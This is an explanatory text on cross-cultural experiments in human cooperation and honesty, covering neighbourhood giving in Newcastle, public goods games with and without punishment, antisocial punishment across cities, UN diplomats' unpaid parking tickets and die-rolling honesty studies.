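Henrich and colleagues sampled few communities in each population. Their average dictator offer for the United States comes from 15 pairs of players in one Missouri community. A study in the English city of Newcastle upon Tyne suggests that behavior may differ considerably within a country, so one community may not represent the whole.

Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill (2011), in *Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City*, compared two neighbourhoods about six kilometres apart. They were similar in size, layout and ethnic make-up, but one was among the most affluent 22 per cent in England and the other among the most deprived 1 per cent. The researchers posted a survey to randomly chosen residents and offered £10 for completing it. The payment form asked whether they wanted to give any of the money to an unknown neighbour, a friend of their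 choice or an air-ambulance charity, depending on the version. Residents were playing a dictator game, though they may not have realised it. The researchers also left stamped letters on pavements, dropped belongings in front of passers-by and counted litter.

| | Affluent neighbourhood | Deprived neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift out of £10 | £5.55 | £1.35 |
| Residents who gave anything | 60% | 20% |
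| Lost letters that reached their address | 20 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
| Acts of littering in 12 hours | 4 | 25 |
| Passers-by who helped with a dropped object | 38 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Passers-by who gave directions to a hospital | 22 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Passers-by who looked for change for a coin | 15 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

The two neighbourhoods differed more in giving than American and Hadza players did in an earlier cross-cultural study. Residents of the deprived neighbourhood gave away 13.5 per cent of the money, about half the lowest average in Henrich and colleagues' dictator games, although they live in a fully commercial society. Market integration cannot explain this, and neither can national culture or the law, which the two neighbourhoods share.

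Some of the gap may come from the method. Residents returned 22 per cent of the surveys in the deprived neighbourhood and 44 per cent in the affluent one, and £10 means more to a poor household. Nettle and colleagues doubt that the value of the money matters much, because larger stakes hardly changed what people gave in earlier experiments. The results for lost letters and litter also make it unlikely that the survey alone produced the gap.

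People in the two neighbourhoods were about equally helpful face to face. Nettle and colleagues suggest that residents of the deprived area avoid starting interactions with strangers but behave normally when an interaction is unavoidable. If so, they may have learned to expect less from other people while caring about them as much as affluent residents do.

The study does not establish what caused the difference. Scarcity and illness may change how people treat each other. But people who could afford to leave the deprived neighbourhood had been doing so for decades, and those who stayed may have differed from the start. Unlike the Hadza researchers, Nettle and colleagues did not follow the people who moved away.

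Comparing two neighbourhoods chosen for their contrast also exaggerates how much it typically matters where people live. In a survey of almost 1,000 people in eight other local neighbourhoods, differences between neighbourhoods accounted for only 7 per cent of the variance in trust.

### Cooperation with strangers in modern nations

Researchers have since run games in far more countries, mostly with larger and more representative samples. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) has the widest coverage, with 125 countries. According to the University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate* (2026), participants could take $100, or take $70 and cooperate with an unknown person from their own country. If both cooperated, $400 went to fighting climate change. Participants had only a chance of being paid.

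Worldwide, 69 per cent cooperated, and national figures ranged from 28 to 92 per cent. Cooperation was more common in countries with less corruption and a stronger rule of law, and less common where people had historically depended on tight networks of kin. Andre and colleagues don't claim to know which is cause and which is effect. Their measure also mixes willingness to cooperate with concern about the climate, which may widen the differences between countries.

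Differences also persisted among migrants living in the same country, and were larger between groups whose ancestors were less closely related. Since these migrants now share an environment, they or their families probably brought norms with them, as diplomats posted abroad sometimes do.

*Homo cooperans* (2026), by the same team, extended the analysis to 101,123 people and found that, almost everywhere, those who expected others to cooperate were more likely to do so themselves. On average, participants guessed that only 47 per cent of people would cooperate, and they underestimated cooperation in 124 of the 125 countries. When the researchers told some participants that most people in the world take climate change seriously, both expectations and cooperation rose. A country's low rate of cooperation can therefore partly reflect mistaken beliefs about other people.

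How countries rank in cooperation depends on the game. In *Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies* (2025), Jin, Romano and colleagues had 3,371 people play a version of the public goods game in which the pot pays out only if contributions reach a threshold. The average contribution ranged from 57 per cent of the endowment in Japan to 67 per cent in Türkiye, and Egyptians gave more than Americans. In an earlier study of 42 nations, where each player could send money to a partner who received double the amount, Americans gave more than Egyptians. With a threshold, contributing can be in a player's own interest if the partner also contributes, so the two games test different things.

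Jin and colleagues studied honour, meaning a person's worth in their own eyes and those of others. People in societies that valued honour highly contributed slightly more to the common pot. They also competed harder, investing more in a contest where the winner took the loser's money. But when the researchers re-analysed data from older games in which being selfish always earns a player more, honour did not predict cooperation.

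Andre and colleagues discuss a 2022 meta-analysis by Spadaro and colleagues of more than 1,500 studies, which detected no significant differences between societies. Most of those studies used students and Western samples, and their rules varied between laboratories, which could have hidden real differences.

### Favouring one's own group

Levels of cooperation vary, but people nearly everywhere treat their own group better. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 18,411 people divided money with partners from their own country, from another country or of unknown nationality. In 39 of the nations, people gave significantly more to compatriots. In the other three they also gave compatriots more, but the difference was not significant. Most of the money was hypothetical, but paying participants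 in three countries made no difference.

The preference for compatriots was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and its strength varied far more within nations (standard deviation 1.25) than between them (0.13). Squaring these figures shows that differences between nations account for about 1 per cent of the variance. Neither the rule of law nor religion predicted how strongly a nation favoured its own. People gave more to everyone when told that their choices would be public, but the extra they gave to compatriots did not change, so a wish to look good at home is not enough to explain the preference.

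Other measures show more variation. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* also reports favouritism in every country, but it was much stronger in some than in others. People who were generally more generous discriminated more between insiders and outsiders.

A pattern found in every nation need not be innate. All 42 of these populations live in modern states, which teach children that they belong to a nation, so the pattern could come from either the brain or schooling.

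The boundaries of the favoured group are flexible. Psychologists at the University of Cologne reported in 2025 that people in 25 nations were more generous towards nations they saw as similar to their own. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, found a similar pattern among herders in northern Kenya, who often compete for pasture and raid each other's cattle. They asked 759 people from four ethnic groups about their norms, and whether someone in a story ought to help a stranger from another group. The more two groups' norms differed, the less people endorsed helping. Physical distance had no significant effect, though distance and cultural difference are hard to separate because they correlate at 0.93.

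Only the Rendille broke the pattern. They endorsed helping the Samburu more often than helping another Rendille clan, even though that clan's norms were closer to their own. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on staying friendly with the stronger Samburu.

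## Group projects with and without punishment

Comparing countries can hardly isolate the effect of one rule, because countries differ in so many ways. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) changed a single rule and kept the same participants. Their 112 students in Zurich played a public goods game with and without the option to fine one another.

The students played in groups of four, with the same payoffs as in the earlier worked example (20 tokens each and *m* = 0.4). Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, some in one order and some in the other. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each of the others had contributed and could then give any of them up to ten penalty points. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10 per cent. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

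In some sessions, the experimenters regrouped 24 people at random after every round. In others, the same four people stayed together, but the experimenters shuffled the order of the contributions on the screen so that nobody could track another player's record.

If all players cared only about money and knew this about each other, the option to punish should have made no difference. Punishing in the last round costs tokens and can't bring any later benefit, so nobody would do it. Threats in the ninth round would then be empty too, and so on back to the first. Everyone would contribute nothing in both conditions. In fact, punishment made a large difference:

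| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment, all rounds | Without punishment, last round | With punishment, all rounds | With punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrouped every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Stable groups | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended. In the last round without punishment, 75 per cent of the regrouped players and 53 per cent of those in stable groups gave nothing. In the last round with punishment, 82.5 per cent of players in stable groups gave everything.

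Players mostly punished people who gave less than the rest, and punished them more the further they fell short. In the stable groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points. That is enough to make free riding unprofitable. In the worked example, seven points would cut the free rider's earnings from 44 tokens to 13.2, far below the 32 earned under full cooperation.

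Fehr and Gächter also followed the worst free riders, those who gave nothing in more than five of the ten rounds without punishment. These people gave 10 to 12 tokens more when others could punish them. The share of players who met this definition also depended on the setting, at 53 per cent of regrouped players but only 20 per cent of those in stable groups.

Punishment was expensive because every fine destroyed money. Stable groups earned less with punishment than without it until the fourth round, but by the last round they earned about 20 per cent more. Regrouped players earned more with punishment only in the last two rounds.

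People paid to punish strangers they would probably never meet again. In a longer working paper with the same title, Fehr and Gächter (1999) attribute this to anger. They compare free riders to the drivers who pushed into petrol queues during the 1979 oil crisis, when Americans fought over places and someone shot a driver dead. In a 2002 follow-up, they made sure that no two players met more than once. Players still punished free riders, and cooperation flourished.

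### How a few free riders unravel a group

Without punishment, players in these games usually start by contributing about half of what they have, which is more than purely selfish people would, and end by contributing very little. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 experiments in which 73 per cent of 1,042 players gave nothing in the final round.

The usual explanation is that many people are *conditional cooperators*, who contribute if they expect others to. Free riders give nothing, regardless of what they expect others to do. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* explains that cooperation in a mixed group is likely to deteriorate, because conditional cooperators become less willing to give when they see that free riders won't.

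Researchers can distinguish these types by asking each player to fill in a schedule, a small behaviour function that states how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* classifies people as conditional cooperators if their entries rise strongly with other people's contributions, and as free riders if they enter zero throughout.

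A hypothetical group of four shows how quickly contributions can fall. Suppose three members are conditional cooperators who each give 12 coins in the first round, and then give the average of what the other three members gave in the previous round. The fourth member always gives nothing. Each conditional cooperator sees contributions of 12, 12 and 0 in the first round, so each gives 8 in the second. Their contributions continue to shrink by a third every round.

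Now replace the free rider with a fourth conditional cooperator, but suppose that all four give only 80 per cent of what the others averaged:

| Round | Coins per conditional cooperator: exact matching, one free rider | Coins per conditional cooperator: 80% matching, no free rider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Cooperation collapses in both groups, although the second contains nobody who is simply selfish. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) conclude in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* that the process in the second group drives the decline in real experiments. Many people want to contribute a little less than others do, so contributions fall towards zero even in a group of fairly cooperative people.

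A conditional cooperator who cannot punish can respond to a free rider only by ceasing to contribute, which also hurts the other contributors. A fine falls only on the free rider. Fehr and Gächter cite a model by Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which a selfish minority can prevent a fair-minded majority from cooperating when there is no punishment, while even a fair-minded minority can enforce full cooperation when there is. *The nature of human altruism* (2003) argues more generally that the environment determines whether the altruists or the egoists in a group prevail.

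The same mix of people can therefore cooperate almost fully or hardly at all, depending on whether the rules allow punishment. But allowing punishment works only because some of them are willing to lose money to punish a free rider. In a group without such people, no one would use the option.

### Choosing to live with sanctions

The students in Zurich had no say in the rules, but in an experiment that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in 2006, players repeatedly chose between a group whose members could sanction one another and a group without sanctions. Most players first chose the group without sanctions. In *Punish or Perish?*, Giberson quotes the researchers' finding that the whole population gradually moved to the group with sanctions and cooperated strongly there, while the other group "becomes fully depopulated". Free riders probably moved because they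 earn well only while there are contributors to exploit, and the contributors had left.

The original experiment had only 84 participants. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated it exactly with 1,008 people in seven laboratories. The result met all their criteria for a successful replication in five laboratories and was weaker but in the same direction in the other two.

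People therefore do not need to foresee an institution's benefits if they can try it and compare it with the alternative. Such comparisons are easier in a laboratory, where people can change groups freely, than in a country.

### Punishing the generous

Both experiments took place in Europe. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) tested whether punishment works as well elsewhere. They had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the game in stable groups of four, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each penalty point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. The students were similar in age and mostly middle class, and nobody learned who had punished them.

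These are the results for nine of the cities:

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

When nobody could punish, students in Muscat gave slightly more than students in Boston. When people could punish, the Muscat students gave little more than half as much as the Boston students. The two groups changed rank when the setting changed, as Lewontin's fruit flies did at different temperatures. Nobody could have predicted from the games without punishment where punishment would work. It raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

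The cities differed little in how harshly people punished those who gave less than they did, but greatly in *antisocial punishment*, which means punishing someone who gave as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, but in some other cities people punished the generous as harshly as the free riders. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). The relationship also held among groups in the same city, so differences between countries cannot fully explain it.

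Revenge was probably one motive. Players who received more punishment in one round gave out more antisocial punishment in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely to have done it. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some players resented "do-gooders" for making them look bad, or wanted everyone to behave alike.

Something the students brought with them seems to have affected how they played. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law, and in countries where more people told the World Values Survey that tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging can be justified. Cities where students later punished generous players also had lower contributions in the first round with punishment, before anyone had been fined.

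Informal punishment worked best where courts were strong, so Herrmann and colleagues conclude that it is a complement to formal law rather than a substitute. Perhaps people who trust courts learn to accept a fine as a judgment on their conduct, while people who don't trust them take it as an attack. The data cannot show whether strong courts or effective informal punishment came first, since a population given to revenge may also find it hard to build good courts. The students of one university also cannot represent a country, given how much two neighbourhoods in Newcastle differed.

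According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, the economist Herbert Gintis noted that six of the countries with the least antisocial punishment scored highly for civil liberties, political rights and press freedom. Chengdu was an exception, with little antisocial punishment even though China scored poorly on these measures.

### How much of the variance lies between groups

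In *Separating individual and group-level cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Nielsen and Pfattheicher (2024) reanalysed ten datasets, including the one from the 16 cities, to estimate the group-level share of variance. The data cover 4,556 people in 1,003 groups, who played 7 to 50 rounds.

Suppose, for instance, that one pair contributes 18 and 14 coins and another contributes 6 and 2. The overall average is 10 and the variance is 40. If everyone had given their pair's average, 16 in one and 4 in the other, the variance would have been 36. The group-level share is therefore 36/40, or 90 per cent. It would be 100 per cent if each person had given the same amount as their partner, and zero if both pairs had the same average.

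In most of these experiments the share started near zero, as it should when strangers have had no chance to influence each other. It then rose for about five rounds and typically settled between 20 and 50 per cent. Several conditions changed it:

| Comparison | Group-level share |
|---|---|
| Punishment impossible / possible | 29% / 58% |
| Players see only the group's average / each member's contribution | 11% / 26% |
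| Groups of eight / groups of four | 5% / 33% |

Each row compares conditions within one experiment. In another experiment, letting players reward one another produced about the same share as letting them punish one another, roughly 80 per cent.

Nielsen and Pfattheicher also estimated the share to expect by the seventh round of a new study with the usual rules. Their central estimate was 20 per cent without punishment and 46 per cent with it. The range around the second figure is 12 to 79 per cent, so the share in one experiment is a poor guide to the share in the next.

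These figures resemble the 24 to 39 per cent that Smith, Larroucau and colleagues found among Hadza camps. The laboratory figures are easier to interpret, because most of the experimenters assigned people to groups at random, while the Hadza choose where to live.

The measure shows how alike the members of a group are, which is not quite the same as how much they influence one another. A player who gives less because the others already give plenty is responding to the group, but lowers the share. Nielsen and Pfattheicher therefore warn against attributing the remaining 50 to 80 per cent to individual differences. That remainder also includes measurement error.

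A high share does not mean that people cooperate, either. In one experiment the share passed 80 per cent in the final round, when many groups had converged on giving nothing.

The measure also leaves out the effect of any rule that every group shares. In Fehr and Gächter's stable groups, contributions rose from 7.5 to 17 tokens with punishment, but a share calculated only from the rounds with punishment would reflect none of that rise.

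Groups converge largely because conditional cooperators match one another, so the group-level share of 20 to 50 per cent partly measures the effect of a common psychological disposition.

### Whether the players are confused

The biologists Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West doubt that contributions in these games show any concern for others. Players may not understand that they would earn more by keeping their tokens.

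In an experiment published in 2013, they told some players nothing about other people. These players put coins into what the researchers called a "black box", which returned an amount to them, and contributed about as much as people who knew they were playing a public goods game. Players who were shown the benefits to others more clearly contributed less. In a later experiment with Claire El Mouden, people filled in contribution schedules for a game against computers, which cannot benefit from anyone's generosity. The players still divided into apparent conditional cooperators and free riders, and those who misunderstood how to earn the most tended to contribute more.

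If this is right, contributions may decline without punishment because people are learning the game rather than because conditional cooperators are losing patience. Players who are unsure what to do may also copy the rest of their group, which would be another possible explanation for Nielsen and Pfattheicher's results.

Defenders of conditional cooperation reply that researchers have found the same types of player with other methods. A study of more than 2,000 people from the general population still found these types after allowing for players' mistakes about which choice earned the most. People may also match a computer's contributions out of habit, because they have learned in daily life that it is usually right to do as much as others do. The experiment with computers shows that people can behave this way without caring about their partners, but it is weaker evidence that they never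 care about them.

The objection is much weaker against the experiments with punishment. Someone who misunderstands the common pot might contribute to it by mistake, but is unlikely to fine other people by mistake in proportion to how little they gave. Confusion also does not readily explain why students in Athens and Boston, who received the same instructions, chose such different people to fine. The objection matters little for the dictator game too, because the player only has to understand that money given away is gone.

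The confusion experiments make it risky to treat early contributions as a measure of natural kindness. They also weaken the evidence for the exact numbers of conditional cooperators and free riders.

### Who guards the guardians

Large societies appoint police, inspectors and judges to punish wrongdoers instead of relying on angry volunteers. These officials might take bribes, so someone has to watch them, and someone else has to watch the watchers, apparently without end.

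*Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians* describes a mathematical model in which the chain can end. People in a large community repeatedly decide whether to trust one another, and those who are trusted decide whether to honour that trust. Others observe only some of these decisions. People gain by cheating if the temptation is large and the chance of being seen is small. Members can also contribute to an institution that watches for cheats and punishes them. This solves the original problem if the contributions are small and visible enough for reputation alone to sustain them, and if the institution turns them into strong enough incentives to honour trust.

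Lie-Panis's example is the shared forests of Japanese villages in the Tokugawa era (1603–1868). Households could easily steal timber unseen, so villages hired "detectives" to patrol on horseback. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that stolen timber is worth 10 to a household and a known thief loses trust worth 50. If the chance of being seen is 5 per cent, a thief loses only 2.5 on average, so stealing is worthwhile. The village then asks every household to pay 2 towards a detective. Everyone knows who has paid, so a household that cares about its reputation pays. If the detective raises the chance of being seen to 40 per cent, the average loss from theft rises to 20, which is more than the timber is worth.

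Nobody in this village has become more honest or more concerned about reputation. The institution used a motive that was too weak to stop theft directly to fund detectives, who could stop it. The detectives may still be corrupt, but villagers can watch a few conspicuous people far more easily than a whole forest.

The detective deters theft only if households already care enough about future losses. Suppose a household is so desperate that a future loss of 50 weighs only as much as a loss of 10 today. It would still contribute the 2 to avoid disgrace, but its average loss from stealing would now be only 4, so it would steal despite the detective. Lie-Panis calls this concern for the future patience, and argues that people are more patient when they are materially secure and have strong social ties.

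Italy offers some evidence that the same institution works better in some places than in others. In 1970 the country created regional governments with identical powers and procedures. The political scientist Robert Putnam and his colleagues tracked them for two decades. They found that governments in northern regions such as Emilia-Romagna were efficient and largely free of corruption, while those in southern regions such as Calabria were slow and unresponsive. This resembles the finding from the 16 cities, but northern Italy was also richer, so the difference in performance may not come from people's norms.

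### Rules that make enforcement pay

In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, punishers lost money for the benefit of others. Institutions that depended on such people would need a good deal of altruism to work. In *How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies*, Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2016) argue that successful institutions avoid this need by making enforcement worthwhile for the enforcer. In some small communities, for example, whoever catches a cheat keeps part of the fine.

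Powers and colleagues start from the *folk theorem*, a result in game theory. It implies that even selfish people can keep cooperating if they interact indefinitely, care enough about the future, and learn enough about each other's past behaviour. They can do so even in very large groups where the same two people never meet again, as long as information about reputations reaches everyone. But the theorem also allows many worse outcomes, and people acting separately may get stuck in one of them. Reputations also become harder to follow as a society grows.

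People can negotiate rules that deal with each of these difficulties. For about a thousand years, assemblies of farmers in Spain have agreed on how much irrigation water each farmer may take, who maintains the channels and what happens to rule-breakers. Between 1200 and 1800, villages in the Italian Alps let families buy or sell rights to the common land only if a majority of the other villagers agreed. Families therefore expected their descendants to live with the same neighbours, which gave them reason to care about the future.

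Merchants in medieval Europe had a way to find out whether a trader had cheated others. Under a system called the Law Merchant, a trader could pay to ask a judge whether a prospective partner had any unresolved disputes, and a victim of cheating could pay to register a complaint. The judge could impose a fine but couldn't collect it. Cheats paid anyway, because an unpaid fine on record would have made it hard to find partners. The merchants funded the system themselves.

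On this account, societies could grow without their members becoming kinder. But Powers and colleagues argue that making rules requires language, self-control and the ability to pursue goals jointly, which other primates largely lack. They trace these abilities to early humans' habit of raising children cooperatively. Human brains therefore play a large role in their theory, but mainly by letting people invent and follow rules, and much less by making them care about strangers.

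Their examples are mostly institutions that succeeded, so they don't show how often people tried and failed. Altruistic punishers like those seen in the laboratory may also have been important where nobody had yet designed a reward for enforcement, because people who are angry enough to confront a cheat don't need a share of the fine to motivate them.

Negotiation takes more time and effort as groups grow, and Powers and colleagues note that an agreement may fail when the group's members or their interests change. People with more influence over negotiations can also write rules that benefit themselves and harm others.

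## United Nations diplomats and unpaid parking tickets

Diplomats at the United Nations in New York come from almost every country, and most of them work within a mile of one another. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity protected them and their families from any penalty for not paying the city's parking tickets. People who had grown up under very different institutions therefore faced the same parking rules in the same city, with no penalty for breaking them.

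In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) used New York City's parking violation records to compare diplomats from different countries. Standard economic models of crime predict that if nobody enforces a rule, people from every country will break it often. If people carry internalised norms, diplomats from countries where officials rarely abuse their positions should park legally even without enforcement.

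### Five years without penalties

Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, with fines of over $18 million. The most common offence was stopping in a loading zone, which typically meant blocking someone's driveway or business entrance. About one ticket in 14 was for parking in front of a fire hydrant.

Fisman and Miguel compared each country's unpaid tickets with an index of corruption at home, based mostly on surveys of experts and investors. The world average on this index is 0, and higher scores mean more corruption. These are nine of the 149 countries:

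| Country | Corruption index, 1998 | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before November 2002 | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 0.50 | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| China | 0.14 | 9.6 | 0.07 |
| Colombia | 0.61 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| United Kingdom | −2.33 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
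| Norway | −2.35 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Diplomats from more corrupt countries generally left more tickets unpaid. For missions of equal size, each extra point on the corruption index was associated with a rise of 0.48 in the natural logarithm of the number of unpaid tickets. Norway scores 3.36 points lower than Nigeria, so the model predicts about 80 per cent fewer unpaid tickets for a country with Norway's score than for one with Nigeria's (*e*^(−0.48 × 3.36) ≈ 0.2).

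This tendency has many exceptions, and the simple correlation between the index and tickets per diplomat is only 0.18. Kuwait had the most tickets despite a better than average corruption score, while Colombia scored worse than average and had practically none. A few extreme countries can distort a simple correlation, though, and the 80 per cent estimate hardly changed when the researchers left out Kuwait.

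Money does not seem to explain the pattern. Rich countries could rent more parking spaces for their diplomats, but the link with corruption was just as strong after the researchers controlled for national income. It also held for tickets issued more than five blocks from the UN between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., when few diplomats would have been parking for work.

Fisman and Miguel cite a similar result from within one country. Andrea Ichino and Giovanni Maggi studied absenteeism and misconduct at a large Italian bank and found that the region employees came from predicted how much they shirked.

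### The city gets the power to remove licence plates

In October 2002 the State Department allowed New York to take the diplomatic plates off cars with three or more unpaid tickets, and the city punished 30 countries this way as a warning to others. The city also gained the right to ask for unpaid fines to be deducted from a country's American aid, but never used it.

Unpaid tickets fell by more than 98 per cent. The average country had 978 in the five years before the change and 11 in the three years after it. A small part of the fall came earlier, after the attacks of September 2001. Fisman and Miguel's estimates still imply a fall of about 97 per cent when paid tickets are included, so diplomats had not simply started paying their fines.

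The penalty removed almost all of the absolute difference between countries. Egypt's diplomats had averaged 141 more unpaid tickets a year than Norway's, and afterwards they averaged a third of a ticket more. The proportional difference may have persisted. The estimated link between unpaid tickets and corruption in diplomats' home countries was about as strong after the penalty as before, although the data are too imprecise to rule out a considerable change in either direction.

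In the invented town's terms, Norway's diplomats had a flat behaviour function, with no unpaid tickets with or without the penalty, while Egypt's had a very steep one. A researcher who arrived in 2003 would have seen two groups of law-abiding drivers and could not have known which group's compliance depended on the penalty.

Fisman and Miguel conclude that in this case enforcement mattered more than differences in norms. The case was favourable for enforcement because the city could easily identify the offenders and took away something they valued. Fisman and Miguel add that in many poorer countries a new penalty "on the books" may never be enforced.

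### Changes during a diplomat's stay

Diplomats committed more parking violations the longer they stayed in New York, and violations rose proportionally fastest among those from the least corrupt countries. If diplomats had been picking up American norms, those from corrupt countries should have committed fewer violations over time. Fisman and Miguel suggest that diplomats grew bolder as they learned, firsthand or from others, that nothing happened to those who did not pay.

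They put the average increase at 8.4 per cent a month. But their regression uses the logarithm of months, which implies a much smaller effect of about 6 per cent each time the length of stay doubles. The same calculation gives about 11 per cent for a country with Norway's corruption score and 4 per cent for one with Nigeria's. Diplomats from the least corrupt countries also started with so few tickets that even a large percentage increase left them with very few.

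Nearly all of the increase among these diplomats came before November 2002, which fits the idea that the absence of penalties weakened the norms they had arrived with. But the evidence is fairly weak. When the researchers compared each diplomat only with his or her own earlier record, the contrast between corrupt and less corrupt countries was no longer statistically significant. The diplomats who stayed longest may have differed from the rest to begin with.

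### Selection, home governments and attitudes to the host

Governments choose their diplomats, so a country's UN mission is not a random sample of its people. Fisman and Miguel argue that UN staff from every country need English, education and experience, which makes them more alike. But they could not test whether corrupt governments send their more corrupt officials to New York, which might happen if postings there are given as favours to the well connected.

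A Norwegian diplomat might also have parked legally because she feared embarrassment or punishment at home. Unlike an absolute ruler, diplomats were exempt from only one small rule and still answered to their governments for everything else. To check whether tickets had consequences at home, Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York, nearly all about the general problem. Diplomats who got tickets early in their stay did not leave sooner. A former city commissioner for the UN told them that in the 1980s missions rarely, if ever, punished staff over tickets. Fisman and Miguel accept that this evidence is not conclusive, since diplomats may have avoided tickets because they expected trouble at home.

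The influence of colleagues is even harder to rule out. Diplomats from one country share an office, and an ambassador may insist that everyone pays. Diplomats from Malaysia, Oman and Turkey had high rates of violations but paid their fines, which looks more like office policy than many individuals each deciding to pay out of conscience. A fifth of the unpaid tickets belonged to cars registered to the mission itself. A mission is a small home-country institution abroad, so diplomats may have brought some of their social environment with them to New York.

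Diplomats' behaviour may also have depended on what they thought of their hosts. In *Cultures of Corruption*, a 2006 version of the study, Fisman and Miguel reported significantly more violations by diplomats from countries where the public viewed the United States less favourably. They gave this result less weight in 2007, because the opinion survey covered only 42 countries and the result depended on the statistical method. Missions from countries that received American economic aid had about half as many unpaid tickets as otherwise similar missions. Unpaid tickets therefore seem to measure goodwill towards the host as well as respect for rules.

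Albergaria and Fávero (2017), in *Narrow Replication of Fisman and Miguel's (2007a) 'Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement'*, re-analysed the data and confirmed the original findings. However, the data were fitted better by a model that allows a separate cause for some missions having no unpaid tickets. For example, a mission of three people might have needed only the two legal parking spaces that every mission had at the UN.

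### Why the differences need not be innate

The diplomats grew up with their home countries' schools, police and officials, so they may have learned there whatever habits they brought to New York. Violations increased during a posting, which suggests that these habits could partly change within a few years. This change is easier to explain if the diplomats had learned the habits, although someone with a fixed temperament may also behave differently after discovering what goes unpunished.

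The penalty's success shows that nearly all the offenders cared more about keeping their plates than about convenient parking. That could be true of people with any genes or upbringing, so it does not reveal innate selfishness either. A better test of upbringing would compare people of the same ancestry who grew up in different countries, but the parking records contain no such comparison.

### Rolling dice in 23 countries

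An unpaid ticket leaves a record that names the diplomat's country, but in an experiment that the economists Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz published in 2016, nobody could find out whether a particular person had cheated. They recruited 2,568 students in 23 countries. Each student sat alone in a cubicle, rolled a die twice in an opaque cup and reported the first roll. Reporting 1 to 5 earned that many units of money, and reporting 6 earned nothing.

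Although no single lie can be detected, a group's average claim can indicate how honest its members were. If everyone told the truth, the average would be 2.5 units, and if everyone claimed the maximum, it would be 5. If everyone bent the rules by reporting the better of their two rolls, the average would be 3.47, and the chance of claiming 5 would be 11/36 instead of the 1/6 for a single roll.

Gächter and Schulz ranked countries by an index of rule-breaking, which combined corruption, tax evasion and unfair politics. Students in countries with less rule-breaking than the world average claimed 3.17 units, while those in countries with more claimed 3.53. The first group therefore took 27 per cent of what they could have gained by lying, and the second group 41 per cent.

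Reports of 6 give an estimate of the share of students who were completely honest, since hardly anyone would invent a roll that pays nothing. Honest people roll a 6 one time in six, so if 8 per cent of a group report it, about 48 per cent of the group are honest. These estimates averaged 49 per cent and ranged from 4 to 87 per cent. They were lower in countries where rule-breaking was common. The share who would claim 5 whatever they rolled averaged 16 per cent and was unrelated to rule-breaking in the country.

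Countries therefore differed more in how many people were partly dishonest than in how many were completely dishonest. Gächter and Schulz suggest this is because most people want to think of themselves as honest, and judge how much they can cheat and still feel honest by how much cheating they see around them.

Fear of consequences at home cannot explain good behaviour in the experiment, because there could be no consequences. The experiment does not test whether norms survive a move, since the students were still living in their own countries. The cause of the differences is also uncertain. The index dates from at least eight years before the experiment, so the students cannot have caused the rule-breaking it measures, but their parents' generation could have both broken the rules and taught its children to be relaxed about them.

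### How much honesty varies between countries

Later work makes the national differences look less impressive. In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) pooled 90 studies of this kind, including Gächter and Schulz's, with more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. They called behaviour "surprisingly robust across countries". On average, participants took only 23 per cent of the possible gain from lying, and the figure hardly changed when the gain rose from a few cents to $50.

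That description is fair in one sense, because people in every country gave up a good deal of money that they could safely have taken. But among countries with a reasonable amount of data, the share of the gain that people took ranged from about 10 to 50 per cent. The gap that Gächter and Schulz found, between 27 and 41 per cent, falls well within this range. Adding the country to the analysis raised the share of variance explained from 37 to 46 per cent.

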